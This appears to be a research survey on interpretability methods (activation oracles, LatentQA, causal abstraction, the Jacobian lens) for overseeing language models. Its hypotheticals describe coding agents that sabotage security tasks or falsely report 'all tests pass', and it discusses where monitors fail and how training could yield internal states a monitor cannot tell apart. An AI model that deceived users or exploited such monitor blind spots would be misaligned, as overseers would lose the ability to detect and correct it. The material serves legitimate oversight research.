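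Huang and colleagues then compared the 16 PCD features and the 16 SAE features whose directions best matched each injected concept. Both lists reliably contained at least one related feature, but the SAE's list contained more that were directly relevant. For denim, the PCD had a feature for mentions of "jeans" or "denim", but one of its closest features for betrayal concerned "functionality" in web forums. An SAE may therefore still be better for someone who wants a readable list of what an activation contains.

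The feature list can also be used to check the decoder. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active features had a label that included "legal or formal contexts". That label also covers full stops and references to future events, so the feature may be active on many prompts unrelated to liability.

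A second example has better support. Llama often outputs that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and about 30% of the decoder's outputs described the model as considering times and dates. Features related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, and this intervention is evidence that the decoder's explanation is right.

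### LatentQA and activation oracles

The decoder without a bottleneck in these comparisons was a LatentQA decoder. Barez and colleagues describe how such a decoder is trained. A language model writes a control prompt meant to give the subject model some attribute, such as a persona, together with a question and answer about that attribute. Researchers record the subject model's activations as it processes the prompt, then fine-tune a second model to answer the question from those activations. The resulting decoder can take any question, whereas a probe detects only the property it was trained on. But the training rewards answers that match the control prompt, whether or not the subject model has taken on the attribute.

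*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended the method to about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about a system prompt, as in the original LatentQA data. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the largest group, the oracle receives the activations at between 1 and 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after them.

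Training the oracle to predict text improved its answers to other kinds of question. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced 60% of the question-answering data with text prediction, keeping the total at 400,000 examples, the oracle did better on most measures. It did best when trained on all three kinds of data, with the full million examples.

They tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, 20 fine-tuned versions of Gemma had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four such auditing tasks. The secret word never appeared in the prompt, so this result is evidence that an oracle can read information that fine-tuning put into the model's weights.

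Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the project, lists several limits. An oracle answers only the questions someone thinks to ask, whereas an SAE can in principle reveal things nobody was looking for. An oracle can also be too capable. If a subject model has noticed several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish, an oracle that reads those facts could draw the conclusion itself and report it as the subject model's belief. Similarly, an oracle that recovers a failed test and a cheerful report could infer deception and report it as the subject model's intent.

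### Answering from recovered text

An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer questions from the reconstruction, which researchers call text inversion. If the coding agent writes "all tests pass" after reading a log of failures, an oracle asked whether the report is honest could recover the words "3 failed" from the activations and answer no. The answer would be correct, but a monitor could give the same answer by reading the log. The oracle would also answer no if the agent had written the line out of habit, so it would not have detected an intention to deceive.

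Text prediction trains a decoder to do text inversion. Predicting the words before an activation is text inversion by definition, and predicting the words after it is much easier for a decoder that can first work out what came before. The PCD's loss creates the same incentive, since its decoder has to continue a passage it can't see. Text inversion could also explain the jailbreak results. The PCD did well on the "Dream" prompt, which contains the harmful request as a complete phrase, and badly on "3 Words", which breaks the phrase into pieces.

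Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how far recovering the input text from activations could explain decoders' earlier successes. They used factual questions that others had used to evaluate such decoders, for example about a country's currency. A LatentQA decoder reading Llama's activations answered 64% correctly, as did an ordinary Llama given the input text and no activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations and gave only this reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. This Llama also averaged 64%, and it matched or beat the LatentQA decoder in four of the six categories.

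Li and colleagues also built a test that text inversion cannot pass. They fine-tuned subject models on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts without the biographical facts. The LatentQA decoder identified the correct country for 72% of the people when the facts fitted stereotypes about their names. Accuracy fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people and to zero when they used invented countries, so the decoder had apparently been guessing from the names.

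In the reverse test, Li and colleagues taught the biographies to the decoder but not to the subject model. The decoder's answers about the subject model still matched the biographies 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. A decoder can therefore report its own knowledge as though it were the subject model's.

Karvonen and colleagues ran their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles scored about 14% on open models, which is low but better than the roughly 5% scored by an untrained decoder. It is unclear how high a decoder could score, because the fine-tuned models themselves answered questions about the same facts correctly in one format and almost at random in another.

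### Same words, different internal states

A stricter check keeps the words fixed and changes the text before them. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen 3 32B puzzles, some of which lacked necessary information. They found 54 neutral phrases in its reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same phrases into its reasoning about the incomplete puzzles. The activations differed because the earlier text differed. But when asked whether the model was missing information, the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when the puzzle was complete.

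On arithmetic problems, the oracle had to predict the answer the model was about to give. It repeatedly said "the number 10", whether the true answer was −8369 or 138. In another test, the researchers edited earlier reasoning so the model would change its mind for a new reason, without changing the words at the point they read. The oracle updated its explanation correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and every time it repeated a keyword from just before that point.

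Many answers were too vague to be wrong. A judge model classed 49.4% of the oracle's answers about reasoning problems as generic, such as "The model is uncertain about the accuracy of its initial calculation." Others were specific but false. While the model worked on a problem about ice cubes, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

The oracles did better on tasks close to their training. Given four possible reasons why the model was changing its approach, an oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few words. This comparison used only 15 questions. The oracles also detected very weak steering towards a pirate persona before it showed in the text. Their ability to detect steering may help explain the Taboo result, because fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can have an effect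 similar to adding a constant vector to its activations.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* also reports that oracles could barely tell whether a model had changed its answer to please a user. Their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, was 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this weak result to poor calibration, since Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything. On a similar task, the original oracle's yes-or-no answers were only 50% accurate, but comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no" yielded an AUC of 0.83. However, the low result was already an AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold may not explain the whole difference.

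### Attempts to fix the training

Bauer and colleagues changed four parts of the recipe:

- **Questions.** They replaced the LatentQA data with questions about what the subject model would write next in its reasoning. Another language model wrote the questions so that the text up to that point would not easily reveal the answer, but the activations plausibly might.
- **Text to predict.** They used the subject model's own reasoning instead of web pages, since the continuation of a web page depends little on what the model is thinking.
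- **Layers.** They gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- **Strength.** They doubled the strength at which the activations enter the oracle.

On their collection of tests, where chance performance scores zero, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Changing only the questions raised it to 0.310, and changing only the text to predict raised it to 0.274. The answers became more specific, and the oracles improved on a test that presents the same words after different earlier text. But Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and report that the oracles still often invent details.

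They found that an oracle's loss at predicting earlier and later text falls reliably with more data, but they warn that the oracle may only be learning surface statistics, with no improvement on tests of what it can read. Oracles they trained on narrow monitoring tasks consistently matched linear probes but never clearly beat them, so an overseer who already has labelled examples may gain little from an oracle.

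Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly makes its answers more reliable. On the Taboo task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Bauer and colleagues expect that natural language autoencoders, which learn by rebuilding activations from descriptions, will eventually provide a better first stage of training than text prediction.

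*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) took the opposite approach and made text inversion an explicit step. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation without being given a question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone, so a person can inspect the text it used. Training rewards reconstructions that preserve the overall meaning, the details, and the names and numbers. On Llama's activations, the method scored 0.608, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA and 0.423 for an activation oracle.

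As the score rose, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats also rose, from under 1% to 28%. The scoring also compares each answer with the source text, so a good score shows that an activation contains the text. That is useful to know, but an overseer who already has the transcript learns little about the model from it.

The obvious baseline for an oracle is a monitor that reads the transcript. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends always testing an oracle without activations as well. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared several methods on Qwen3.6-27B, using tests for sycophancy, lying under pressure, reward hacking and other behaviour. An oracle trained on both text reconstruction and behaviour prediction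 had a mean AUC of 0.796, while a separate, more capable model that read only the transcript scored 0.828. Qwen itself scored 0.907 after being trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a role separate from the assistant. Written reasoning would probably have raised the monitor's score further, but the transcripts contained none.

### Blind spots that training creates

Training an oracle on the model that an overseer suspects can make the oracle less accurate, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without saying it, and trained a separate oracle on each version. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on a version with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on a version with the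 same one.

These figures are for versions that had trained only on the word game and gave hints willingly. The differences were smaller for versions that refused to discuss the secret. A linear probe could still find the word inside an oracle that failed to name it, so the oracle had received the information but had learned not to report it. One possible reason is that the same secret lay behind every activation in that oracle's training, so it did not help to tell one example from another. The same would be true of a goal that never changes.

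The simplest remedy is to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the flaw appeared, but such a version may not exist. Some behaviours emerge during pretraining and others have no clear starting point, according to a 2026 study on LessWrong. The study's two oracles, each trained from a model that already had an unusual behaviour, rarely identified that behaviour.

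## Why predicting well differs from knowing causes

A variable can help predict what a model will do without causing it. Suppose a coding agent receives equal numbers of security tasks, such as rewriting a login check, and routine tasks. It sabotages 20% of the security tasks and 2% of the routine ones. A "security topic" feature is active in 90% of the security tasks and in the 10% of routine ones whose code mentions a password. The feature predicts sabotage because both depend on the type of task, but it has no influence on whether the agent commits sabotage.

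| Security-topic feature | Sabotage rate when a researcher observes this value | Sabotage rate when a researcher sets this value |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 18.2% | 11% |
| Inactive | 3.8% | 11% |

Nine out of ten runs in which the feature is active are security tasks, so the observed rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%. If a researcher switches the feature on in every run, half the tasks are still routine, so the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. Switching it off also gives 11%. The usual notation is $P(Y\mid x)$ for the rate when $x$ is observed and $P(Y\mid do(x))$ for the rate when $x$ is set.

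An overseer with time to read only some of the transcripts should still start with those in which the feature is active. But deleting the feature would not reduce the sabotage. If the agent moved to a job with only security tasks, the sabotage rate would be 20% whether or not the feature was active, so a monitor built on it would stop working.

Inside a transformer, a tool can miss a common cause whenever it reads only part of the model's state. The activations at all token positions in one layer together determine the model's next-token probabilities, so nothing outside them can be a hidden common cause. A tool that reads only a few features or a single token leaves out the rest, which may include the real cause.

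### Grouping inputs by their effects

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014), Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt worked out how groupings based on prediction relate to groupings based on effect. In their main example, an image may contain a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither, and a system such as a neuron may respond to it. The horizontal bar makes a response more likely. The vertical bar has no effect on the response, but a hidden cause tends to produce both. The probabilities below follow from those Eberhardt gives for this example in the slides *Causal Macro Variables*.

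| Image | Response when observed | Response when an experimenter presents the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| Vertical only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Horizontal only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

The columns differ because an observed image is also a clue to the hidden cause, while an image that an experimenter chose is not. With $c$ for the hidden cause,

$$P(Y\mid x)=\sum_c P(Y\mid x,c)\,P(c\mid x),\qquad P(Y\mid do(x))=\sum_c P(Y\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

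Grouping images by the observed probability gives four groups. Grouping them by effect gives two larger groups, each made up of whole groups from the original four. According to the Causal Coarsening Theorem, grouping inputs by their effects nearly always merges groups with different predictions without splitting any group whose members share a prediction.

Chalupka and colleagues later corrected the theorem's conditions, and *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) restates the corrected version. It holds two groupings fixed, the grouping by effect and a grouping of inputs that are equally likely under every value of the hidden cause. Among distributions with these two groupings, the exceptions have measure zero, so a distribution drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

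Two activations with different effects on sabotage can predict the same rate of it, but only if two influences cancel exactly. Suppose activation A leads to sabotage in 50% of security tasks and 10% of routine ones, and activation B in 40% and 0%. With equal numbers of each task, setting A gives a sabotage rate of 30% and setting B gives 20%. Now suppose A is equally common in both kinds of task, but B is three times as common in security tasks. The sabotage rate is then 30% among tasks where A is observed. Security tasks make up 75% of those where B is observed, so the rate there is also 0.75 × 40% = 30%. If security tasks made up 60% of the total instead, the observed rates would differ, at 34.0% for A and 32.7% for B.

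This is less reassuring for AI models. Reliably distinguishing 34.0% from 32.7% takes about 20,000 runs with each activation, so in practice a near match is as much of a problem as an exact one. Training also doesn't draw distributions at random. If developers penalised a model whenever a monitor predicted sabotage, training might favour internal states that the monitor can't tell apart even though their effects differ.

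### What the theorem offers an overseer

A method that kept every predictive distinction would almost certainly keep every causal distinction too, even without experiments, but it would not identify which distinctions were causal. In the table of bars, the four observed probabilities are evenly spaced and don't show that the vertical bar has no effect.

A researcher can answer this with a few experiments. Since all the inputs in a predictive group have the same effect, the researcher can test one input from each group and merge the groups whose results match. For the bars, four tests give 0.17, 0.17, 0.83 and 0.83, which leaves two groups.

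Chalupka and colleagues tried this on simulated images. They trained a small network on the labels that the procedure produced and used it to edit images to switch the response on or off. About 40% of the first edits failed. The researchers added the true result of each edit to the training data, and after 20 rounds only about 6% failed. By then the edits changed the horizontal bar but not the vertical one. The initial failures show that a network trained on correctly labeled images may still be wrong about altered ones, which is a concern for anyone who edits activations.

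The procedure also needs an outcome to measure. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) extended it to cases where nobody has specified the effect in advance, which is closer to the position of an overseer who doesn't know what misbehaviour to expect. But if the outcome is very detailed, every input may have its own distinctive effect, and Huang, Lu and Tolbert point out that there is then nothing to merge. This is probably true of activations with thousands of continuous entries if the outcome is the exact probability of every next token. The activations may fall into a few groups if the outcome is only whether the agent sabotages the task.

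### Why a tight bottleneck breaks the guarantee

The theorem starts from the complete predictive grouping, but practical interpretability tools keep much less information. A bottleneck forces them to merge inputs whose predictions differ, which can put inputs with different effects in the same group.

Suppose we change the bar example so that the hidden cause is the stronger influence, and a response follows one third of images with only a horizontal bar and two thirds of those with only a vertical bar. The other two probabilities stay at 0 and 1. If an experimenter chooses the image, the response rate is two thirds with a horizontal bar and one third without, and the vertical bar still has no effect. A tool that can sort the images into only two groups predicts best by splitting them on the vertical bar, which carries 0.24 nats of information about the response, compared with 0.06 for the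 horizontal bar. The tool would therefore keep the vertical bar as its variable and drop the horizontal bar, even though only the horizontal bar, of the two, affects the response.

Testing one image per group no longer helps, because each group contains images with and without a horizontal bar, and the result depends on which image the researcher picks. Eberhardt illustrates the problem with total cholesterol. If one type of cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease and another lowers it, raising the total has no definite effect. An SAE feature that was active both when a model wrote fiction about a liar and when it lied to its user could be ambiguous in the same way. Steering with the feature might change the fiction, the model's honesty or both.

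### The causal information bottleneck

One remedy is to change what the bottleneck rewards. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace the information that a summary $T$ gives about an outcome $Y$ with the control that it gives over $Y$. Their method minimises

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I_c\big(Y\mid do(T)\big)$$

The first term is the amount of information stored, as in the ordinary information bottleneck. The second, causal information gain, measures how much setting $T$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. In the altered bar example, setting the horizontal bar reduces this uncertainty by 0.06 nats, while setting the vertical bar doesn't reduce it at all. The causal bottleneck therefore keeps the horizontal bar when it has room for two groups and $\beta$ is high enough.

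Nobody can set a summary directly, only the detailed state that it summarises. Simoes and colleagues define setting $T$ to a value $t$ as choosing at random among the states that $t$ may stand for:

$$P(y\mid do(t))=\sum_x p^*(x\mid t)\,P(y\mid do(x))$$

The weights $p^*$ are based on the assumption that all states are equally likely to begin with. This works for a handful of discrete states, but for a language model it would give weight to activations the model never produces, so a researcher would need to choose a more realistic distribution.

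Estimating an effect doesn't always require an experiment. If the records include the common cause, a researcher can calculate the effect for each value of that cause and average the results, which is called backdoor adjustment. In the sabotage example, someone who knew which tasks concerned security would find a 20% rate in those tasks and a 2% rate in the others, whether or not the feature was active. Weighting the two kinds of task equally gives 11%, the same result as switching the feature by hand.

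Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three simulated problems where they knew the correct summary:

- **Odd and even.** Whether a number is odd or even influences the outcome, and there is no hidden common cause. With all the weight on control, the method found the correct summary in 100% of runs.
- **Confounded addition.** Two yes-or-no inputs affect the outcome only through their sum, while a third variable influences both the outcome and one of the inputs. The method identified the sum in 98% of runs.
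- **Gene mutations.** Four possible mutations accompany differences in the body mass of mice, partly because two strains of mouse differ in both. One mutation has no effect at all, and another matters only when two others are present. The method found the correct four-way grouping in 95% of runs.

The ordinary information bottleneck failed to find the correct summary when there was a common cause. These results show that the objective works as intended on small problems, with at most 16 input states in the gene example. The researchers specified which variable to adjust for, and the method handles only discrete variables. Rewarding control also doesn't ensure that the summary keeps rare causes, since they give little control over an average run.

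### Causal abstraction and a worked swap

The causal bottleneck looks for a summary of one set of variables. Causal abstraction tests a whole proposed explanation, an algorithm with named steps, against the network. Beckers and Halpern developed the formal theory, and Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) says the algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on any of the algorithm's variables has the same result as the matching intervention on the network.

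Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy one variable from the source run into the base run, and let the base run continue. They then compare the network's answer with the answer the algorithm gives after the same swap.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses addition as an example. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, records whether there is a ten to carry, and then adds the tens digits and the carry.

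1. The base is 27 + 64. The ones digits add up to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. The source is 18 + 11. The ones digits add up to 9, so the carry is 0 and the answer is 29.
3. The swap puts the source's carry into the base. The tens digits of the base still add up to 8 and its last digit is still 1, but there is nothing to carry, so the algorithm's answer becomes 81.

If the network also changes its answer from 91 to 81, the swap is evidence that the network has a carry variable at the chosen location. A record of correct sums could not have provided this test, because it would not include 27 + 64 = 81.

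In the network, the carry may be spread over many of an activation's entries. Researchers therefore use an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rearranges the activation so that one part is supposed to hold the carry. They swap that part and convert the result back:

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{carry part of }\phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{the rest of }\phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

Distributed alignment search trains the map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps for which the answers match.

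The same procedure could test the earlier account of the coding agents that write "all tests pass". An overseer might propose an algorithm with a variable for whether the user already believes the tests pass. Copying that variable's value from a run with a convinced user into a run with an unconvinced one should make the deceptive agent leave the line out, while the habitual agent should still write it.

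### The non-linear representation dilemma

The test depends on how much freedom the alignment map has. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted and four other conditions hold, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must preserve enough information to identify the input, and every possible output must be reachable from every layer. The algorithm's steps must fit into the network's layers in the right order.

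The proof works because a swap combines parts of two activations, and the combination usually doesn't correspond to any activation the network would produce on its own. An unrestricted map can convert each such combination into whatever activation yields the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network only turns the resulting activation into an output.

Experiments showed that flexible maps can do this. In one task, a model must complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested an algorithm for this task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all of them. The maps also scored perfectly on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On a small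 network for comparing pairs of inputs, the maps scored over 80% before the network was trained.

The researchers call this a dilemma. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the problem but could miss variables that a network stores non-linearly. Allowing non-linear functions could make any explanation pass, and there is no agreed rule for how complex a map may be.

One reply is that considering only linear maps may do little harm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This is weak evidence, because most searches have used linear tools. Linear maps also tracked the Pythia model's learning much more closely than non-linear maps, which scored well from the start. The paper also ties the dispute over linearity to which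 operations on a network should count as evidence.

Another reply is to require the map to work on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested their non-linear map on names that were not in its training data, it scored poorly. This suggests that it had memorised the training names instead of finding a general variable for the sentence's structure. Overseers can run the same check, and also try the map on an untrained copy of the network. If it scores as well there, the score is no evidence about what the trained model learned.

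### Linear maps can also mislead

*Parasite Features* weakens the first reply. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that even a linear map can pass the swap test by connecting two directions that are unrelated in the model. One direction separates the inputs, and moving the activation along the other changes the output. Suppose that a model's activations differ between security tasks and routine ones along one direction, and that moving them along a second direction makes sabotage more likely. If a map joined the two, swapping the topic would also move the activation along the second direction. The experiment would then appear to show that the topic causes the sabotage, which is the mistake that interventions were supposed to prevent.

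The researchers proved that such a map exists whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction relative to the push the second requires. Under stricter conditions, they proved a similar result for rotations, the more limited maps that distributed alignment search normally uses. They then looked in Pythia-1B for a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, they made the model behave under swaps as if it followed this rule.

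The carry in the addition example is a less obvious case. Rotations had failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more flexible maps found one that changed answers as the algorithm required. When the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model evidently hardly needed the supposed carry variable, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. The same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no sensible method of addition would do.

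Plotting the two dimensions helped distinguish the cases. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, activations from singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced the corresponding verbs. For the carry and the gender rule, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. A swap is therefore more convincing when the model already uses the direction in normal runs and deleting that direction damages the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

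### What interventions add, and what they leave open

Researchers can use interventions to settle questions that they can't settle by observing ordinary behaviour. For example, they can rule out the security-topic feature as a cause of sabotage. They can also test values that never occur in the data, such as by changing a goal that a model otherwise pursues in every conversation. It is hard to know where to intervene, but predictive methods can at least suggest candidates among the variables that do vary in the data.

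Even a successful intervention may not single out one explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To locate the variables, researchers have to assign each one a separate part of the network, and the test then covers that assignment too. An overseer who wants to monitor or remove an intention needs this extra step, because knowing that the model behaves as if it had the intention doesn't show which activations to watch.

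Even a correct causal grouping may not match the distinctions that matter to an overseer. Kinney and Watson (2020) argue in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* that grouping by effect sometimes keeps distinctions a decision-maker has practical reasons to ignore, and sometimes merges cases the decision-maker has reasons to keep apart. For instance, grouping internal states by whether they lead an agent to write "all tests pass" would put the mistaken coding agent's state together with the deceptive agent's.

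## The Jacobian lens: variables chosen by their effect on future words

Most of the methods above choose variables that reconstruct or predict something well, and researchers test afterwards whether those variables have any effect. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, uses a causal measure from the start. It describes an activation by listing the words it makes the model more likely to write, now or later. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

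### How the lens works

Researchers build and use the lens for one layer as follows:

1. They run the model on a passage of ordinary text and record its activations.
2. They calculate how a tiny change in the activation at one position would change the final layer's activation at that position and at every later one. The result is a Jacobian, a table with the derivative of each final entry with respect to each current entry.
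3. They average these tables over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, which gives one square matrix for the layer.
4. To read a new activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's own last steps, which turn a final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.
5. They sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

In symbols,

$$J_\ell=\underset{s\,\le\,t}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial h_{\ell,s}},\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

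where $h_{\ell,s}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $s$, and $f_t$ is the final layer's activation at position $t$. The average covers all the passages and every pair of positions in which $t$ is the same as $s$ or later. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the second-to-last layer as the final one, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

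A derivative from a single passage reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word and how that passage uses the concept. Averaging over many unrelated passages leaves mostly the general tendency.

Once the matrix exists, every token has a fixed direction at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the score of token $w$, before the softmax, as

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{d_w\cdot h_\ell}{r},\qquad d_w=(\Gamma J_\ell)^\top u_w$$

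Here $d_w$ is the token's direction, $u_w$ is its row of $W_U$, $\Gamma$ holds the model's learned scaling of each entry, and $r$ is the overall size that the normalisation divides by. Dividing by $r$ affects all tokens equally, so a token's rank depends only on the inner product between the activation and the token's direction. In effect, the lens provides a linear probe for every token in the vocabulary without labelled examples.

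*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, illustrates the result with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the continuation. The lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25.

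### Why a derivative and not a regression

Two older lenses also turn a middle activation into a list of tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, which amounts to replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers arrange information differently and the logit lens often produces nonsense there. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer,

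$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\big)$$

and training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's actual output probabilities as closely as possible. It therefore has a predictive objective, unlike the Jacobian lens.

Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation. One reviewer, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, treats the tuned lens as a form of regression. It uses what the activation contains now to predict what the final layer will probably contain, including related concepts that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative measures what the model would be more likely to say if a concept were very slightly stronger. Such a small change doesn't set off the later computation,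 so the result stays closer to what the activation already represents.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that the strength of "spider" in a middle activation is either 0 or 1. The residual stream carries this value unchanged to the final layer, and later layers also write "eight" with strength 1 whenever "spider" exceeds 0.5. In a regression on many examples, both final values rise by 1 when "spider" rises by 1, so the tuned lens reads "spider" and "eight" equally strongly. The Jacobian lens instead uses the derivative, which is 1 for "spider" but 0 for "eight" because a tiny change at 0 or 1 never crosses the threshold. Real layers respond more gradually, so the Jacobian lens will also pick up some later computation.

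Regression would also give weight to a feature that merely accompanies sabotage, like the security-topic feature in the earlier example. A derivative wouldn't, because strengthening that feature while holding everything else fixed has no effect.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the expected output. They checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. They also measured how well each lens predicted the model's next token.

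| Lens | Map to the final layer | Finding the intermediate concept | Predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Second | Better than the Jacobian lens in most layers |
| Tuned lens | Fitted to the model's output | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative | Best on all six sets | Worst in most layers |

On a prompt whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from about two fifths of the way through the network, which displaced "Mars". In early layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. A predictive objective thus favoured a readout that gave little information about the activation. On two-step factual questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept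 changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's or the logit lens's direction for it.

Most of the Jacobian lens's gain over the logit lens seems to come from measuring effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version that measures only the effect on the current token, and Nanda notes that it only mildly outperforms the logit lens in their figures. But Gurnee and colleagues describe the different versions as fairly consistent, and they told Nanda that even the current-token version reads early layers better. Nanda attributes the gain from later tokens to models looking up facts before they use them. For example, a model that reads "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" immediately, even though that is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that counts only the next token is therefore unlikely to show it.

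In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the readout into predictions of the next few tokens and a small number of concepts. Separating the two this way made the lens better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, however, the Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The Jacobian lens is expected to predict the next token poorly, but the post reports that it also did worse on a task where the theory behind it predicts an advantage. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the advantage may depend on the model having more intermediate steps for the lens to show.

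### Swapping one concept for another

The lens averages the effects of tiny changes, so a large change in a particular prompt could have a different effect. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped concepts directly. They put the directions of two words into a matrix $V$, read off the activation's coordinates $c=V^\dagger h$ along them, and exchanged the two numbers:

$$h'=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

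Here $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. The rest of the activation stays the same. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in its activation changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken middle step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

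Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the middle-step swap had worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

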